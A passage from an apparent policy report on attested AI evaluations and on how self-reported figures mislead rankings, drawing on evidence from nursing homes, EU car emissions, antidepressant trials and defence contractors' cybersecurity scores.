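1. The developer supplies its model in encrypted form, and the auditor supplies the test questions in the same way.
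2. The protected environment loads both, along with the program that runs and scores the test.
3. The system calculates a digital fingerprint of the program, the model and the questions. Changing any of them would change its fingerprint.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, together with the fingerprints and a signature from the hardware.
5. A reader checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those that the developer and auditor published.

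If the hardware is secure, the signature proves that a particular program ran a particular test on a particular model and produced the published score. The developer doesn't see the questions, and the auditor doesn't see the model. Schnabl and co-authors built a prototype and ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. The prototype shows that the idea works, but not what resources it would need for the largest models or for agents that need to use other software.

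Readers still have to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such environments. Readers also need evidence that the model with that fingerprint is the one customers use. The developer could provide this by running its public service in the same kind of hardware and letting customers check the fingerprint. A signature on one run doesn't show that it was the only run, so a developer could do ten and publish the best unless it had to register every run in advance.

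Attestation doesn't improve the test itself, so Developer A in the earlier example could get its misleading 22% attested. The method helps comparison most when two developers run the same program and the same questions, because matching fingerprints show that neither changed the test. OpenAI and Anthropic could run OpenAI's model on Anthropic's private test of 33 bioweapons questions without OpenAI seeing the questions or Anthropic seeing the model. They would still have to agree beforehand on the harness, the number of attempts and what counts as cheating, because the hardware would sign the result whatever rules they loaded.

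## Other sectors that replaced self-reports with tests or records

Outsiders have checked too few AI safety claims to know how large the errors usually are, or whether some developers' errors are larger than others'. Some older industries have better evidence. Nursing homes, carmakers and drug companies have all had their reports compared with a second measurement of the same thing, and American defence contractors were about to have theirs compared too.

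For ranking organisations, the average error matters less than how much it varies between them. If every nursing home left out 40% of its residents' falls, the home reporting the fewest would still have the fewest. If some homes left out most of their falls and others left out none, the home reporting the fewest could be the one that left out the most.

### Falls and staffing in nursing homes

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has published comparisons of nursing homes since 1998 and star ratings since 2008. *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite* explains that the ratings cover staffing, residents' outcomes and health inspections. Homes used to report their own staffing, and they still report some outcomes, including falls.

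In 2017, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began requiring nursing homes to submit daily staffing data from payroll records, which show each employee's hours and which CMS can audit. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) used these data to track about 15,650 homes. Staff worked an average of 3.85 hours per resident per day, but this average obscures a weekend drop of about 17% in staffing and 38% in registered nurses' hours.

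The payroll data are probably more accurate than the nursing homes' old self-reports. But finding out how far each home had overstated its staffing, or whether the ranking changed, would take both figures for each home over the same dates.

*Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* argues that CMS's payroll-based measures of staff turnover miss a growing group of short-term workers. Homes may not have hired these workers to improve their figures, since they also came to rely more on contract staff after the pandemic. But residents of two homes with the same official turnover could still have very different experiences.

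The evidence on falls is stronger because it comes from two records of the same events. When a nursing home resident breaks a hip and goes to hospital, the hospital files an insurance claim whether or not the home reports the fall. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* compared hospital stays with the homes' own reports for 13,179 homes.

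| Reason for hospital stay | Stays found | Share reported by the homes |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with major injury | 98,669 | 60.0% |
| Severe pressure ulcer (bedsore) | 39,894 | 67.7% |

Homes with low reporting rates reported 33.0% of falls, while those with high rates reported 94.3%. At roughly these rates, a home with nine serious falls in a year would report three and a home with four would report all four, so a family comparing the two would pick the home with more than twice as many falls.

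Chance explains some of this spread. Homes with at least one such fall had about eight on average, and a home with only one could report only 0% or 100% of its falls. If every home had eight falls and a 60% chance of reporting each, about two-thirds of homes would report between 43% and 77% of them. The observed groups are further apart than that, so the homes' reporting rates probably differ, though by less than the gap between 33.0% and 94.3%.

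### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

European carmakers' official fuel and carbon dioxide figures come from a standard laboratory test rather than plain self-reports, but the test conditions may not match how people drive. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have also had to carry a device that records their actual fuel consumption. According to the European Environment Agency's *Real world emissions for cars and vans* (2024), manufacturers collect the readings remotely or through the car's diagnostics port, and national authorities collect them at inspections. If a regulator suspected that a manufacturer had left some cars out, it could compare the two sets of readings.

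The European Commission published its first results in March 2024, for cars registered in 2021. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* gives the gaps for petrol and diesel cars, and MLex's *Actual CO2 emissions from new EU passenger vehicles show discrepancies* (2024) gives the gap for plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that drivers can charge. The real-world average for plug-in hybrids is from Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy*. The other averages in the table are calculated from the gaps.

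| Engine | Official average | Average on the road | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | About 146 g/km | About 181 g/km | 23.7% |
| Diesel | About 154 g/km | About 181 g/km | 18.1% |
| Plug-in hybrid | About 40 g/km | 139.5 g/km | About 3.5 times the official figure |

Plug-in hybrids still came first, but their lead over petrol cars shrank from 73% to 23%. The smaller official lead of petrol over diesel almost disappeared. (These are averages for the cars people bought, so they don't show which engine would be cleaner in the same car.)

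CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* reports that the Commission removed 288,231 vehicles for reasons such as very low mileage, leaving a sample of 617,194 cars, about 7% of those registered in 2021. The sample included 9.8% of that year's diesel cars but only 5.0% of its petrol cars, according to the Commission's report on EU Monitor. The Commission therefore calculated the gap separately for each engine type.

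The error for plug-in hybrids arises largely because drivers charge the battery less often than the official calculation assumes. This can distort a comparison between carmakers even if none of them cheats. Suppose half of one company's sales are average petrol cars and half are average plug-in hybrids, while a second company sells only small petrol cars with an official figure of 110 g/km. If the Commission's average gaps apply, the first company's cars average 93 g/km in the laboratory, below the second's 110, but about 160 g/km on the road, above the second's 136.

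Comparisons over time can fail in the same way. The ICCT (2024), a research organisation that studies transport emissions, compared official figures with fuel use that drivers had logged on a website. Between 2009 and 2022, official emissions from combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5% on the old test's scale. Emissions on the road fell by only 5.8%, so about 70% of the apparent improvement did not occur in real driving. Drivers who log their fuel aren't typical, but that matters less for the trend if the same kind of driver took part throughout.

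One possible explanation is that carmakers got better at designing cars for the test, much as AI developers can train models on published test questions.

Regulators first changed the test. A new laboratory procedure, introduced in 2017, roughly halved the gap. According to Ariadne (2025), a German research project, the Commission now also plans to use on-road data from the meters to revise the emissions figures assigned to plug-in hybrids under carmakers' fleet targets. That would reduce the reward for selling plug-in hybrids that their owners rarely charge.

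### Drug trials that journals never saw

Doctors learn about new drugs largely from medical journals, and drug companies heavily influence which trials appear there. But to sell a drug in the United States, a company must register the trials it intends to use as evidence with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it runs them. The FDA therefore knows about the disappointing trials too, and its reviewers judge each one by its original plan.

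In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the published articles. *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises what they found.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published | Published with a positive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 14 | 11 |

The FDA judged 38 of 74 registered antidepressant trials positive, or 51%. Journal articles covered 51 of those trials and presented 48 as positive, or 94%. The articles also made the drugs' effects look 32% larger than the FDA's data did.

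The bias favoured all 12 drugs, but not equally. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the share of trials that stayed unpublished ranged from none for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion. Using the FDA's data instead of the journals' cut fluoxetine's estimated effect by 10% and nefazodone's by 41%. If two drugs with errors like these worked equally well, a doctor relying on the journals could think one was about 50% more effective.

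Even published trials weren't always reported honestly. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the original 74. Ten negative trials in the larger set were published as positive, in articles that left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one.

Companies also published negative results in a less visible form. A pooled analysis combines several trials in one article, so a favourable average can hide a trial that failed on its own. *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome* cites a finding by de Vries and colleagues that 41.1% of negative antidepressant studies appeared in pooled analyses, while 96.3% of positive ones were published in stand-alone articles. Pooling is a legitimate method, but a rule that only required results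 to be published somewhere would not catch this difference.

Reporting seems to have improved since the first study. Subtracting the original trials from the larger set suggests that companies published about 11 of 16 negative trials of the newer drugs, compared with 14 of 36 for the older ones. This estimate is rough because the two studies may have classified some trials differently, and it doesn't show how honestly the results were reported in the extra articles.

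Reporting bias also varies by type of drug. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* describes it as strong for antidepressants and weak for antipsychotics, again by comparison with FDA data, so an estimate for one group would have been wrong for the other.

### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

American defence contractors that handle sensitive information have to meet 110 security requirements. Most assess themselves and submit a score to the Pentagon. Scores range from −203 for meeting none of the requirements to 110 for meeting all of them.

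The Pentagon also has stricter versions of the same assessment. According to slides from DIBCAC (2020), its team of cybersecurity assessors, a contractor's own assessment gives "basic" confidence, a government review of its documents gives "medium", and watching its staff demonstrate the controls gives "high". All three use the same scoring method, so a second assessment can show how far off the first one was.

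The defense contractor MORSECORP gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired put the score at −142, which is 246 points lower on a 313-point scale, and found that the company had implemented only 22% of the controls. MORSECORP left the old score in the government's system until June 2023 and later agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle fraud allegations, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

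Prosecutors go after bad cases, so the MORSECORP case is weak evidence about the typical contractor. There appears to be no official comparison of self-assessed and independently assessed scores across the industry. Companies that sell compliance services publish surveys on the subject, but they gain if contractors look unprepared. It therefore isn't possible to tell how large the average error in self-assessed scores is, or whether those scores rank contractors correctly.

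The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme began with self-assessments in November 2025. Its second phase, due on 10 November 2026, was supposed to provide better evidence by requiring many contractors to pass an assessment by an outside organisation. The Pentagon says it suspended that phase on 13 July, but that self-assessments and some government assessments continue.

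Cost was the main reason. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that some small suppliers faced bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an assessor, and were reconsidering whether to do defence work at all. Poireault's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that about 80,000 companies were expected to need the outside check. ExecutiveGov reports that 92 organisations were authorised to do the checks in December 2025, which works out to about 870 companies for each one.

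Some of the cost of certification was for work other than the check itself. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing on 18 November that it had received a quote of just under $200,000, which covered preparation and repairs as well as the assessor's fee. Contractors that handle sensitive government information already had to meet the security requirements, so part of the money would have gone on work they should already have done. Witnesses also complained that the government marks too much information as sensitive, which forces companies to protect more than they need to.

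The phase was still on hold at the time of the hearing. In the meantime, the Pentagon could choose contractors at random for its remaining government assessments, then publish the average difference between the government's scores and the contractors' own, along with how much that difference varied. It could learn a good deal this way, and it would cost far less than certifying every contractor.

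Since 2011, Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, has required manufacturers to have test results from a recognised laboratory and approval from an independent certification body. The year before, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, applied for the label for 20 products that didn't exist and obtained it for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The fake applications showed that false claims could easily earn the label, but not how many real manufacturers had made them. A regulator could test AI auditors similarly by sending them a safety report with serious faults planted in it.

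### When an error changes the ranking

The ranking is right if every organisation's figure is wrong by the same proportion, but if the proportions differ, it holds only when the reported gap is large enough to outweigh the difference in errors. The table applies this to the sectors with enough data, and the last column shows how much the figures for two equally good performers could differ.

| Comparison | Errors | Apparent difference between equals |
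|---|---|---|
| Petrol and diesel cars | Road figures 23.7% and 18.1% higher | 1.05 times |
| Two antidepressants | FDA estimates 10% and 41% lower | 1.5 times |
| Petrol cars and plug-in hybrids | Road figures 1.24 and 3.5 times as high | 2.8 times |
| Two nursing homes | 94.3% and 33.0% of falls reported | 2.9 times |

Official emissions from petrol cars were about 3.7 times those from plug-in hybrids. That ratio is above 2.8, so the plug-in hybrids really were cleaner. Official emissions from diesel cars were only 1.05 times those from petrol cars, and petrol cars lost that advantage.

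The error for petrol and diesel cars was the closest to uniform, but it still varied enough to cancel out a small lead. Even a uniform error would mislead anyone who needs the absolute level, such as a driver budgeting for fuel, a government with a climate target or a regulator applying an AI threshold.

The nursing homes and the drug trials are the clearest cases of uneven error, and AI safety shares the conditions behind them. The organisation that benefits from a good figure decides what to count, and leaving something out is easier than inventing a result. In the four-part model of a reported result, this is reporting bias. With the plug-in hybrids, the method affected results unevenly because one test suited one kind of product much better than another. Gringras's harness experiments showed the same kind of effect in AI.

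AI has no second record like the ones that exposed these errors, which covered every organisation and which none of them controlled. Hospitals bill for treating a fall even if the nursing home doesn't report it, and the FDA learns of a trial before anyone knows the result. An AI developer can run a safety test, dislike the score and discard it, leaving no record outside the company. Serious incidents sometimes leave evidence with the victims, as the attack on Hugging Face did, but most dangerous abilities will never cause an incident that an outsider could count.

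AI developers are therefore most like the defence contractors, because nobody has measured either group's errors across the industry. Unlike the developers, though, the contractors share a scoring method. A reader has no grounds for assuming that two developers' errors are the same size, and can't calculate how large a gap between their scores would indicate a real difference.
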